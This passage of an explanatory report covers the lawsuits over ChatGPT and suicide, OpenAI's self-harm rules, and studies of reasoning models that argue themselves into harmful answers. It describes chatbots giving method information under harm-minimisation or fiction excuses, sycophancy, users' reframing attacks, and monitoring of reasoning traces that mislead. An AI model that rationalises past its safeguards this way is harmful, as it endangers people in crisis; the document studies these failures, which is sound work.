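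All four families also rely on section 401(a) of California's Penal Code, which makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide. Private plaintiffs can't prosecute a crime, so they use the statute through negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a law meant to protect people can count as negligence. Only Zane's parents also allege manslaughter, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.

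The legal claims therefore don't reliably show what ChatGPT did. Joe Ceccanti's widow sues under the same law on aiding suicide as Amaurie Lacey's father, although only Amaurie allegedly received instructions. The statute also covers encouragement, so it fits Zane's final conversation better than Amaurie's. If ChatGPT really interpreted Amaurie's request as being about a chore, its answer is hard to call deliberate aid, although his father can still argue that OpenAI was careless in building a system so easy to fool.

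### From 12 cases to 33

On 14 November 2025, lawyers for the November plaintiffs asked for one judge to manage their seven cases and the Raines' case together. OpenAI supported the request, but Matthew Raine and First County Bank opposed it. The bank represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Judge Stephen Murphy heard the arguments on 30 January 2026 and granted coordination on 3 February (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026).

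His order covers 12 cases, including *Raine v. OpenAI*. He left out a thirteenth because he had no evidence that the plaintiffs had given proper notice of it, which may explain why Daily Journal reported that the Raines' case had joined 12 others. He also paused all the cases until a trial judge took over, which made OpenAI's scheduled motion for a pause unnecessary.

Coordination lets one judge handle evidence and preliminary disputes for the whole group. It doesn't merge the suits or require a single trial. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, notes that coordination doesn't address the merits.

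In June 2026, Kristie Carrier sued OpenAI over the death of Alice Carrier, making much the same product liability and negligence claims as earlier suits (Tech Justice Law, *Carrier v. OpenAI*, 2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits. Two are from people who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis and who have since begun to recover. The third concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026.

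Mathias's family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that he asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself. According to the suit, it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone, and it romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers. This is another allegation of encouragement, and the published account doesn't mention any method information. Mathias died six months after OpenAI's October 2025 update on responding to people in distress, so OpenAI can't answer this suit, as it might answer the earlier ones, by saying it has since improved its safeguards.

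Focal News had counted 33 coordinated suits by 1 December 2026. They are now before Judge Ethan Schulman, with no known ruling on the merits in any of them. The closest is a procedural decision in a separate federal case brought by the estate of the man in the murder-suicide. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss that case because his mother's estate was already suing in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused the mother's death by encouraging delusions is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused her son's suicide.

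### The states' suits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had done so in June. Bernard and Hendrix describe the main charge as making unfounded safety claims for products that were harmful, especially to children. Their examples include promoting or assisting suicide, giving dangerous medical advice and feeding delusions. A second set of claims concerns the collection of children's data.

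The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT deals with young users, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. In the same statement, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it asked for policies that cover the whole industry, not just one company.

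The eight new complaints add less evidence than their number suggests, because the states coordinated them, share the same lawyers and use long identical passages. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that the complaints also refer to the families' wrongful-death suits, but a state doesn't confirm a family's allegation by repeating it.

The states may have an easier task than the families. A family has to connect ChatGPT's replies to one person's death, while a state arguing that OpenAI misled consumers can focus on the difference between what the company advertised and how the product behaved. The states point out in their complaints that some of ChatGPT's guardrails are easy to get around. A test with an invented teenager is useful evidence of this, even though nobody was harmed.

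### Why the stated reason matters in court

To use product liability law, the families must first show that ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a service, which would take it outside that law's stricter standards. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an earlier suit against the company behind the chatbot Character.AI, offers limited guidance. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reads it as treating the chatbot as a product where the claims concerned specific design features. According to Mondaq, the judge left the question open. The case settled before a court could resolve it.

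Robin Feldman, a law professor, described the wider question to Daily Journal as whether AI models are more like libraries or active advisers. A safety rationale makes a reply more like advice. A chatbot can tell a particular user that a lethal amount is information that will keep them safe, or thank them for explaining why they need it, while a reference book can only print the figure.

The rationale also bears on whether OpenAI gave an adequate warning. The company can point to the crisis lines and cautions in ChatGPT's replies, but the families allege that it failed to warn users and parents about ChatGPT itself. A caution that an act is deadly doesn't tell anyone that the chatbot may give harmful advice, and for a suicidal person it can itself be method information. OpenAI's position would be stronger in a case like Nelson's if ChatGPT gave a clear and accurate limit to someone who wanted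 to live and he exceeded it.

The reason a user gives for asking also affects whether OpenAI could have foreseen the use. OpenAI's defence in *Raine v. OpenAI* includes "unforeseeable use", and the same argument would be much stronger in some of the later suits than in others. It is strongest against Amaurie Lacey's father, because Amaurie gave a false purpose that ChatGPT had not suggested. But ChatGPT's initial hesitation suggests that OpenAI had anticipated such questions, in which case it should have expected excuses too. The published tests of such excuses can't show what OpenAI knew at the time, since they came out after Amaurie died. The argument is weakest against Joshua Enneking's family, whose lawyers say he disguised nothing and was trying to get himself reported.

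Feldman told Daily Journal that a court will also weigh the alleged defect against how fixing it would affect the product. This favours narrow remedies, such as having the chatbot withhold method information but continue the conversation.

In November 2026, OpenAI argued in suits over a Canadian mass shooting that courts should not hold it to a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats, as Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*. The distinction is partly fair, because ChatGPT has no patients and never meets its users. But this argument would make it harder for OpenAI to defend risky advice as harm minimisation, because clinicians allow that only within the kind of care OpenAI says it doesn't provide.

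## OpenAI's rules on self-harm and their failure in long conversations

For years, OpenAI has given its models written instructions on how to answer people who want to die. The Raines' lawyers argue that the company weakened these instructions twice, in May 2024 and February 2025, to keep people using ChatGPT. The published rules support only part of that argument. OpenAI has forbidden its models to enable self-harm in every version of the rules since 2024. It has also told them to stay in the conversation, and it acknowledges that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer.

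### From refusing to staying

In July 2022, OpenAI's guidelines told ChatGPT to decline requests for inappropriate content. Fortune (2023) gives content that promotes hate or glorifies violence as examples. The *News Alert* from the Raines' side quotes the suggested reply, "I can't answer that", and describes the guideline as a rule to refuse conversations about self-harm outright. But a rule about requests for content doesn't specify how to respond when someone says they feel suicidal and requests nothing. A one-line refusal would withhold method information from that person but also leave them without support.

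The lawyers date the end of this policy to 8 May 2024, when OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec. But according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines sued, the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language. If so, the change began more than a year before GPT-4o came out.

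| Version | On self-harm | On the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, July 2022 | Decline requests for inappropriate content | Reply with, for example, "I can't answer that" |
| Model Spec, May 2024 | "must not encourage or enable self-harm" | "should not change or quit the conversation" |
| Model Spec, February 2025 | The same words | "should never change or quit the conversation" |
| Model Spec, October 2025 | The same words, with the supportive approach extended to risk that the user only implies | The same words as in February |
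| Section for ages 13 to 17, December 2025 | Extra care with suicide, self-harm and requests for secrecy | Encourage support offline, and emergency help if danger is imminent |

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) divided its instructions into objectives, rules and defaults. Developers and users could override defaults but not rules. The ban on enabling self-harm was a rule, while the instruction to stay engaged was a default that included a reminder of the ban. The lawyers describe staying engaged as the primary directive and the ban as secondary, which reverses the order in the document. OpenAI also wrote that it had not yet used the Spec in that form, although parts of the Spec were based on earlier training documents. Its publication five days before GPT-4o's launch therefore doesn't show how the company trained that model.

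Two other passages in the 2024 draft were looser than the ban. Under the first, models were never to refuse to transform or analyse text that the user had supplied, "notwithstanding the rules stated above", as long as they added no significant new information. Read literally, that included tidying up a suicide plan. In the second, about shoplifting, OpenAI accepted that a model might answer a differently framed question with a similar outcome, such as by giving tips on deterring shoplifters that a shoplifter could use. A shop can absorb the losses, but the same tolerance applied to information about lethal amounts produces the ceiling-and-target problem.

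### What the February revision changed

The February 2025 revision, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), kept the wording of the self-harm ban and applied it at platform level, which developers and users cannot override. The lawyers say the revision downgraded the ban to taking care in risky situations and trying to prevent imminent harm. But the phrase about risky situations comes from a section heading, and imminent harm is covered by a separate rule, whose examples in a later version include a gas leak and unsteady scaffolding. Nothing in the self-harm rule allowed a model to help when death was not imminent.

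The lawyers also object that OpenAI left suicide out of its list of disallowed content. That could matter if models give less weight to rules under a heading about care than to rules under one about prohibition, but nobody has published evidence that they do. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, warned that rules at the same level could conflict. OpenAI avoided that problem here because the ban outranked the instruction to stay, which was only a user-level default.

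OpenAI's examples show what it meant by staying. In one, a user says they might kill themselves. OpenAI marks three replies as violations: one that disclaims being a therapist and gives a helpline number, one that urges positivity, and one that changes the subject. The acceptable reply acknowledges the person's feelings, suggests talking to someone they trust and gives crisis lines. In another example, a user asks how to hide extreme dieting, and the acceptable reply declines and offers to discuss alternatives. ChatGPT instead gave advice when the Center for Countering Digital Hate's tester asked how to hide her eating habits.

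So the wording favours OpenAI's reading, in which staying with a person in distress is better than ending the conversation. That reading also has some clinical support, since Moore and colleagues cite research that talking about suicidal thoughts can benefit patients, provided the conversation is sensitive to their circumstances. A model could follow both instructions by refusing the method question and continuing to talk, although the lawyers call the two an impossible contradiction.

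The plaintiffs have a better argument about what the rules left out. "Never" has no exception for a conversation that has gone on for hours, or for someone who has disclosed several attempts. The published self-harm rules gave the model no way to hand such a person over to a human. In its August statement, OpenAI said that people reviewed cases of users planning to harm others, and that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons. Moore and colleagues describe the review more broadly, as covering risks of physical harm. By OpenAI's account, the model had to continue the conversation with someone who might have told nobody else, and could only keep suggesting that they seek help.

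The wording of the rules doesn't show why OpenAI wrote them this way, and only the company's internal records could. The lawyers allege that its goal was to hold people's attention, and OpenAI denies that this is its goal. The lawyers note that the share of Adam Raine's chats containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% in January to 17% in April, after the February revision, but a worsening crisis would produce the same rise.

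A rule in the Spec is also weak evidence of what a model will do. OpenAI published another revision, *Model Spec* (2025), on 11 April and acknowledged that its production models did not yet fully reflect it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the Spec as partly a description of its models and partly a target for them. This gap between the rules and the models' behavior weakens the lawyers' case that the February wording caused ChatGPT's replies, but it also means OpenAI can't use that wording to show that ChatGPT was safe.

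### Later additions

On 22 October 2025, the lawyers complained that the guidelines were unchanged since Adam's death. Five days later, OpenAI's revised *Model Spec* (2025) raised the ban to root level, so even OpenAI's system messages cannot override it. It also called for the same supportive response when the context strongly suggests a risk to someone's life, even if the person has not stated any intent.

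One of the new examples shows a user who describes a financial crisis and then asks where to buy an ordinary item. The acceptable reply addresses the user's safety and doesn't answer the shopping question. The reply that breaks the rule expresses sympathy and then answers the question. Under this rule, sympathy doesn't make method information acceptable, and the chatbot must still take earlier distress into account when the next question seems ordinary. In Amaurie Lacey's case, the chatbot allegedly failed to do this despite an even clearer warning, since he had just asked how to kill himself.

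OpenAI also narrowed the exception for transforming a user's own text, so that a model may not refine dangerous details and must still follow the self-harm rule. In an example about explosives, a user says they want to build a bomb and asks for a calculation. One reply that OpenAI forbids refuses, then does the calculation in case the user was only curious. OpenAI labels this "Denies the intent but helps anyway". ChatGPT allegedly made a similar excuse for Adam when it offered him realistic detail if he was asking as a writer. The self-harm section has no such example, although it needs one at least as much.

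Elsewhere in the Spec, OpenAI tells models to assume good intentions when a user's purpose is unclear, and never to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. This instruction is part of the rule on illicit behaviour, where it protects ordinary users from being questioned about their motives. It would be a mistake to apply it to self-harm, because someone who asks about a lethal amount may need to be asked directly about suicide. The chatbot should withhold the amount whatever they reply.

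In December, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced the Model Spec's section for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI committed to putting teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encouraging offline relationships and support, treating teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and setting clear expectations. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. OpenAI was also introducing software to predict users' ages, with the teenage rules applying by default when a user's age is uncertain.

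The new section bears on the trust rationale because it calls for extra care with requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. A chatbot that offers to keep a child's suicide attempt secret breaks that rule. The announcement doesn't explain the hardest part of the job, which is how a model should stay in the conversation and also get an unwilling teenager to someone who can help.

### Safe completion

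OpenAI used to train its models mainly to judge the request, answering in full if it seemed harmless and refusing if it seemed harmful. This works badly when the same question can come from a toxicologist or someone planning an overdose. Once a user makes the purpose seem harmless, the method does not limit how much detail the model provides.

Safe completion, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, judges the safety of the model's answer instead of the user's request. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes two stages of training. The model first learns from example answers that follow the written policy for each kind of request. It then writes its own answers, and automated graders score each one separately for keeping to the safety policy and for helping the user, either by answering or by explaining what it can't provide and offering a safer alternative. The training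 multiplies the two scores and reinforces answers with a high product, so an answer with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however useful it is.

This should reduce all-or-nothing failures. Even if a model accepts a user's false claim to be writing a novel, it should still leave out the lethal detail, because the grader will penalize the detail itself. The user also gets more than a bare refusal. OpenAI says the result is sometimes "a partial or high-level answer instead of detail that could be unsafe".

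For suicide, though, the high-level answer may be unsafe. A list of methods without instructions is still method information, and so is a general remark about which is more survivable. Suppose one reply withholds all of this and offers support, and gets hypothetical scores of 1.0 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness. Another gives a general overview of methods and gets 0.8 for both. Multiplying the scores gives 0.5 and 0.64, so training would favour the overview. The result depends heavily on the safety grader, which would have to score the overview below 0.625 for the supportive reply to win.

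One possible example is GPT-5's list of six self-harm methods in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's comparison, although that comparison can't isolate the effect of safe completion. OpenAI claims that GPT-5 cut less-than-ideal responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o, but that figure can't isolate the effect either.

Partial answers can also add up to instructions over a conversation. A user who gets a general overview can ask which part matters most, then ask for an explanation of that part, and each reply may look acceptable alone. A grader would have to consider everything the model had already told the user.

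### How safeguards weaken over a conversation

In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. It gave the example of a chatbot that offers a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent but, after many messages, gives an answer that breaks the company's rules. OpenAI also acknowledged that its classifiers, the software that should block such answers, sometimes underestimated how serious the content was. The company was working on carrying a warning from one chat to the next, so that the chatbot would take into account suicidal intent a user had expressed in an earlier chat.

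A long conversation is dangerous even if the model's safeguards don't weaken. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of giving method information each time a person in crisis asks for it. Over 100 independent requests, the chance that it does so at least once is 63%. OpenAI's admission means that the chance per request can also rise during a conversation. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to ask the same question early and late in otherwise similar conversations.

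Of the several possible explanations for the rise, accumulated context has the most evidence. A model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so dozens of intimate or permissive messages can influence what comes next. Moore and colleagues cite experiments in which models' stated beliefs and use of tools differed substantially after ten rounds of discussion. Those experiments did not concern self-harm, but they support the general mechanism.

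Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy, or agreement with the user, in more than 70% of the chatbot messages they analysed. A sycophantic model may accept an excuse or endorse someone's hopelessness, but the chat logs don't show that sycophancy led to method information.

Rewards for user approval could produce that agreement. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained why it had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought had weakened the signal that limited flattery. This is good evidence that rewarding approval can distort a model's behaviour, but the update came out two weeks after Adam Raine died, so it can't explain what ChatGPT told him.

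There is less evidence about memory. OpenAI reported in the same account that stored facts about a user sometimes made flattery worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory could also protect people. If a chatbot has stored a user's disclosure from last week, it can respond more cautiously to today's request for fiction. Storing only the user's hobbies and pet names will make it friendlier but no more careful.

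### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

Two months after its admission, OpenAI claimed progress in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI put its weekly users at about 800 million that month, so this is roughly 1.2 million people a week. Sam Altman had earlier estimated that 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT before dying by suicide, which the *News Alert* cites as an admission. He reached that figure by multiplying worldwide suicides by the share of the world's population that uses ChatGPT, not by counting conversations.

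OpenAI tested its updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. It scored the model as 91% compliant with its desired behaviour, up from 77% for the previous version, which reduced failures by about three-fifths. The company estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations.

OpenAI chose the conversations, defined the desired behaviour and ran the graders. It picked hard cases on purpose, so multiplying 9% by 1.2 million would not give the number of people who get a bad reply each week. A reply can also fail without giving method information, for example by leaving out a helpline. The long conversations scored better than the general test, which suggests that the two sets differed in difficulty and that comparing them can't show whether length still matters. Whether the 95% refers to whole conversations or single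 replies also makes a large difference. If each reply had an independent 5% chance of failing, a conversation with 20 risky turns would contain at least one failure 64% of the time.

### Real logs and simulated clients

Real conversations would be a better test, but outsiders rarely get to see them. Moore and colleagues used separate codes for chatbot messages that acknowledged someone's pain, discouraged self-harm, or facilitated it by giving methods or guidance. A sympathetic reply can also contain dangerous information, which a single score for supportiveness would not show.

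The researchers examined how chatbots responded after each of 69 messages in which users disclosed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Chatbots acknowledged the person's feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or referred them to help in 56.4%. In 9.9%, they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. That is about seven cases, so the true rate for people like these could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 20%. The range is wider still because several of the messages may come from the same person. The published rate combines encouragement with facilitation, so it doesn't show how many replies gave method information, or how many presented it as harm minimisation.

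The count may be too low. The researchers counted only what happened within three messages of a disclosure, so they would have missed a chatbot that responded well at first and gave a method an hour later, which is the failure OpenAI described. They also set a strict threshold for the language model that coded messages about harm, which reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. About four-fifths of the chats involved GPT-4o, so the findings are limited evidence about newer models.

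*Do No Harm* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with simulated counselling clients. A language model played the clients, giving them consistent personalities and problems based on collections of counselling dialogues. The clients adapted to each reply over several turns, and some presented harmful requests as safety measures or harm reduction. GPT-4o then judged whether the replies were unsafe. The attacks succeeded between 71% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. GPT-5.1 had the lowest rate, and two models built for counselling did no better than the general ones, at 81% and 88%.

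The software chose the messages most likely to make the model fail, so those rates reflect a persistent adversary rather than an ordinary client. Most failures did not involve explicit harmful information, which appeared in 27% of cases on average. "Toxic empathy", in which a model puts its rapport with the client above safety, appeared in 44%. Simpler attacks drew harmful information in up to 29% of cases but toxic empathy in at most 25%. Realistic clients therefore made the models more willing to validate dangerous behaviour, but not much more likely to give harmful details.

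Every attack in the comparison ran over several turns, so Xu and colleagues can't separate the effect of length from the effect of a convincing story. Still, a developer that checks only whether a model named a method would miss most of what went wrong in these conversations, including the agreement and affection that may make a later request harder to refuse.

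## Reasoning traces in which models argue themselves into answering

The 2025 lawsuits concern GPT-4o, which doesn't write a reasoning trace before it answers. Studies of traces therefore can't explain what ChatGPT told Adam Raine or Amaurie Lacey. They can only suggest how a model might recognise a request as dangerous and still answer it.

In the cases so far, outsiders had only the replies. They could see that ChatGPT labelled a list of toxic amounts as prevention, or offered Adam writing as a reason for asking, but not whether the reason came before or after the decision to answer. With a reasoning trace, a researcher can sometimes see how the model arrives at a justification.

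### Harmless training, harmful answers

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested nine open reasoning models, including two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning, Nvidia's Nemotron and a research model called s1.1. The models had between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Their developers had started with models that mostly refused harmful requests and trained them further on subjects such as mathematics and programming.

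On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, the original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning models did so between 60% and 95% of the time. GPT-5 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and Yong and Bach counted anything above 1 as harmful, including a mostly unhelpful reply with one useful detail. These rates therefore overstate how often the models gave full instructions. For self-harm, though, that standard would be about right, because one detail may be enough to make an attempt lethal.

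The researchers then used GPT-5 to look for self-jailbreaking in the traces. It flagged sentences in which a model recognised that a request was harmful and then gave a reason to fulfil it. To check its accuracy, Yong and Bach labelled 250 traces by hand. By their labels, 94% of the traces GPT-5 flagged contained self-jailbreaking, and it flagged 93% of the traces that did. Depending on the model, between 20% and 60% of harmful answers followed a trace with self-jailbreaking. GPT-5 found none in the traces before the other harmful answers, so many of those must have another cause.

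Yong and Bach sorted the excuses into six types. A model might assume that the user meant well, treat the request as hypothetical, point to a possible benefit, speculate about a legal exception, or suppose that the purpose was education or fiction. Asked how to steal shoppers' card details, for example, one model supposed that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this. The model did the reframing for the user, which the testers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate and Northeastern had to do themselves.

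The models don't seem to have copied these excuses from their reasoning training data. s1.1 learned to reason from only 1,000 examples, and the researchers found none of the common phrases, such as "maybe the user", in them. Measurements of s1.1's internal activity suggest instead that the training made it more inclined to comply with requests in general. One plausible reason is that maths problems always call for a solution, so a model trained on little else gets no practice in declining.

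The models could still recognise harmful requests. In more than 85% of the cases of self-jailbreaking, the model also identified the request as harmful or illegal in its trace. When the researchers asked directly, the models classed 95% to 99% of the StrongREJECT requests as unsafe. The second result is limited evidence of this ability, because every request in the set was harmful and a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

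Yong and Bach retrained the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 with just 50 added examples of careful reasoning about safety. Its harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 80% to 5%, and it did as well as before on maths and science. About 37% of the retrained model's safe answers still followed a trace with self-jailbreaking, so self-jailbreaking doesn't always lead to a harmful answer.

The new training protected the model less well against WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts that use thousands of tactics to get past safeguards, than against plain requests. The model still gave harmful answers to about 20% of the WildJailbreak prompts, down from 91% before the training.

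### The belief that a warning is enough

In the second paper from October 2025, *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues examined how the reasoning goes wrong by dividing each trace into three stages: identifying a risk, analysing it and deciding how to respond. They ran 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts and used other language models to judge whether the trace identified a risk and whether the answer was harmful. In nearly 80% of the harmful answers they analysed, the trace had identified a risk before the model answered. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 93.7%.

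These shares are much higher than Yong and Bach's, probably partly because the definitions differ. Mao and colleagues appear to count every case where a model identifies a risk and then answers anyway, whereas Yong and Bach require a sentence that justifies answering. The WildJailbreak prompts also contain tricks, so the user may sometimes have supplied the excuse for answering.

Mao and colleagues found three types of reasoning in these cases.

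| Model | Warning | Benign reframing | Logical fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.0% | 40.9% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 58.5% | 39.2% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9% | 36.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.2% | 38.6% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0% | 36.9% | 4.2% |

In "warning", the model decides that a disclaimer will make a harmful answer acceptable. In "benign reframing", it reinterprets a malicious request as harmless, such as a student's question. In "logical fallacies", complicated or contradictory instructions in the prompt lead it to a faulty conclusion. Multiplying the two figures for DeepSeek-R1 suggests that in about 53% of all its harmful answers, the model had first decided that a warning was enough.

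This is the closest match in the research on reasoning traces to the documented cases. The Associated Press, for example, found that ChatGPT typically warned the invented 13-year-olds against an activity before giving a detailed plan for it.

Despite its name, the category covers only disclaimers placed beside harmful content, not warnings that are themselves method information, such as a lethal amount given as a limit to stay under.

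Mao and colleagues suggest that the models never clearly learned when to withhold an answer altogether. If so, safe completion will help only when its safety grader penalises dangerous details even when the surrounding text is careful.

Chain-of-Guardrail, a remedy for self-jailbreaking, retrains a model on corrected versions of its own reasoning traces. A classifier first identifies the type of self-jailbreaking. In one version, the model rewrites its analysis of the risk and the resulting plan. In the other, it keeps the original trace and adds a check that catches the mistake. Training then skips the faulty passage so that the model learns the correction without learning the error.

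For Qwen3-32B, the average rate of harmful answers across five safety tests fell from 39.8% to 6.1% with rewriting and to 9.9% with the added check. Its average score on science, maths and programming tests fell by about one point with rewriting and two with the added check. SafeKey, an earlier method, made the model about as safe as the added check did but lowered its average score by more than ten points. On the smaller Qwen3-8B, SafeKey was slightly safer than either version of Chain-of-Guardrail but again reduced reasoning performance more.

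The weakest result came from a test in which another model keeps rewording a request until it works. With rewriting, 17% of these attempts still succeeded against Qwen3-32B, down from 80%. I would watch this number most closely because several people in the earlier cases also kept rewording their requests.

In the same experiments, the three Qwen3 models gave harmful answers to only 12% to 14% of the StrongREJECT requests before any retraining, far below the rates Yong and Bach found. The two teams scored answers differently, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that learning to reason doesn't always undo a model's safety training. Yong and Bach blame developers of open models who train for reasoning and leave safety out.

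### A self-harm request, sentence by sentence

*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works through a self-harm request in its main text, which neither of those papers does. Its dataset contains 1,018 traces from four open reasoning models, and each of the 56,931 sentences has one of 16 labels for its role in the trace. Some labels mark steps towards harm, such as overriding a refusal or supplying dangerous knowledge, while others mark caution or neutral reasoning.

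To show that the labels also work elsewhere, Kakkar and colleagues applied them to ordinary chat models that they had asked to reason aloud. One of these, Mistral-7B-Instruct, received a direct request for self-harm instructions with no stated reason. They print its response with the dangerous parts removed.

| Step | What the model wrote | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Self-harm is a serious mental health concern that needs professional help | Risk acknowledgement |
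| Permission | It would give general advice anyway, "for the sake of this question" | Refusal suppression |
| Advice to seek help | Professional help is highly recommended | Safe alternative |
| Instructions | Practical guidance on self-harm, continued over more than one passage | Domain knowledge |

In the permission step, the model sets aside its own concern in half a sentence and continues, with hardly any argument. The reasoning includes no assumption that the user is a researcher or a novelist, and no claim that the instructions will make anything safer.

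The advice to seek help is harder to classify. Kakkar and colleagues define a safe alternative as something offered in place of the harmful content, but here the harmful content followed immediately. Their label "performative safety", for a caution that accompanies harmful content without preventing it, arguably fits better. The choice of label matters for monitoring chatbots, because software that checks whether replies recommend professional help would count the advice in this reply's favor. The Raines allege a similar pattern over several messages, in which ChatGPT gave crisis resources and then answered the next question about methods.

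The example is only one response from a small model, and the researchers chose it as an illustration. It isn't part of the main collection, whose listed categories of harm don't include self-harm. Its advantage over the other evidence is that Mistral-7B-Instruct, like GPT-4o, is a chat model without a separate reasoning stage. But nobody asked GPT-4o to reason aloud in the conversations behind the lawsuits.

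The main collection also complicates the idea that models argue their way into harm. For each trace that began to carry out the harmful task, Kakkar and colleagues examined the five sentences before the point where it began. In about 70% of these traces, those sentences contained neither caution nor justification. Across the whole collection, only about 5% of sentences disabled a safeguard or justified complying, while 39% supplied harmful knowledge.

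This is a reason not to assume that every harmful answer has a rationalisation behind it, but it doesn't contradict Mao and colleagues outright. They looked for recognition of risk where a model assesses the request, which may come well before the five sentences that Kakkar and colleagues examined. The prompts and models also differed.

People labelled 691 sentences, with good agreement, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full collection. The researchers report that the overall mix of labels was similar in the two sets, which is reassuring, but Claude could still have mislabelled individual sentences. The team kept only traces that an earlier project had judged harmful or partly harmful, so the collection can't show how often models behave this way.

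### Whether the trace produced the answer

A trace may not reflect what determined the answer. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, May 2026) compared traces with answers in seven open models. An automated classifier labeled one as harmful and the other as not harmful in 3% to 12% of samples, depending on the model and prompt set.

In one of their examples, a user asked a 14-billion-parameter model for simulated messages encouraging self-harm and suicide, and said they were for research. In its trace, the model planned examples "realistic enough to be useful for the research but not actual harmful content". It then wrote messages urging the reader to die. They contained no method information, but they were the kind of harmful content the model had planned to avoid.

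Chrabąszcz and colleagues describe the research purpose as a loophole that persuaded the model the content was safe. I think a simpler explanation is that the plan was impossible, because a realistic message urging someone to die is harmful content, and the model carried out the half that the user had asked for. On this view, a careful reader could have predicted the answer from the trace, and the classifier was wrong to rate the trace as safe.

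Yong and Bach offer the best evidence that excuses affect what follows. In 102 cases, they stopped s1.1 at the sentence containing the excuse and had it regenerate that sentence until the excuse was gone, leaving the earlier text unchanged. The original sentences raised an internal measure of compliance by 3.1 and lowered a measure of the request's perceived harmfulness by 2.9. The replacements changed both by 0.2 or less.

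That experiment measured the model's internal state, not its final answer. In a separate test, the researchers raised the measure of perceived harm just after an excuse, and the model refused more often. When they attached excuses from s1.1's traces to the original requests, previously safe models complied. An excuse that one model wrote for itself thus worked on other models much as a user's reframing does. The excuses probably contribute to harmful answers, but a more direct test would remove only the excuse from a trace and count how many answers changed.

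Chance also affects whether a model gives an unsafe answer. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) studied small models that had learned to reason about written safety policies from other models' reasoning traces. When they sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt, many of the prompts that had first received an unsafe answer received a safe one more than half the time.

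Their printed example is a request about making a fictional virus more dangerous. In one response, the model cited its safety policies and declined. In another, it considered a policy on harassment and hate, found no violation, and concluded that it could answer because the user had expressed no malicious intent. The model had written rules to reason about, but it picked an irrelevant one and treated compliance with it as permission. A model could make the same mistake with a question about overdose if it checked for malice without considering whether the user was in despair.

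If traces are sometimes misleading, a developer could monitor the model's internal activity instead. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained small classifiers on that activity and compared them with language models that predicted from the trace alone whether the answer would be harmful. They scored each monitor by how often it ranked a harmful case above a safe one, where 50% is guessing. The language models scored between 66% and 88%, and the better kind of internal classifier averaged about 92%. But the internal classifiers caught only about 40% of the harmful answers that followed a safe-looking trace, with false alarms on 5% of safe cases.

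### How much of this concerns self-harm

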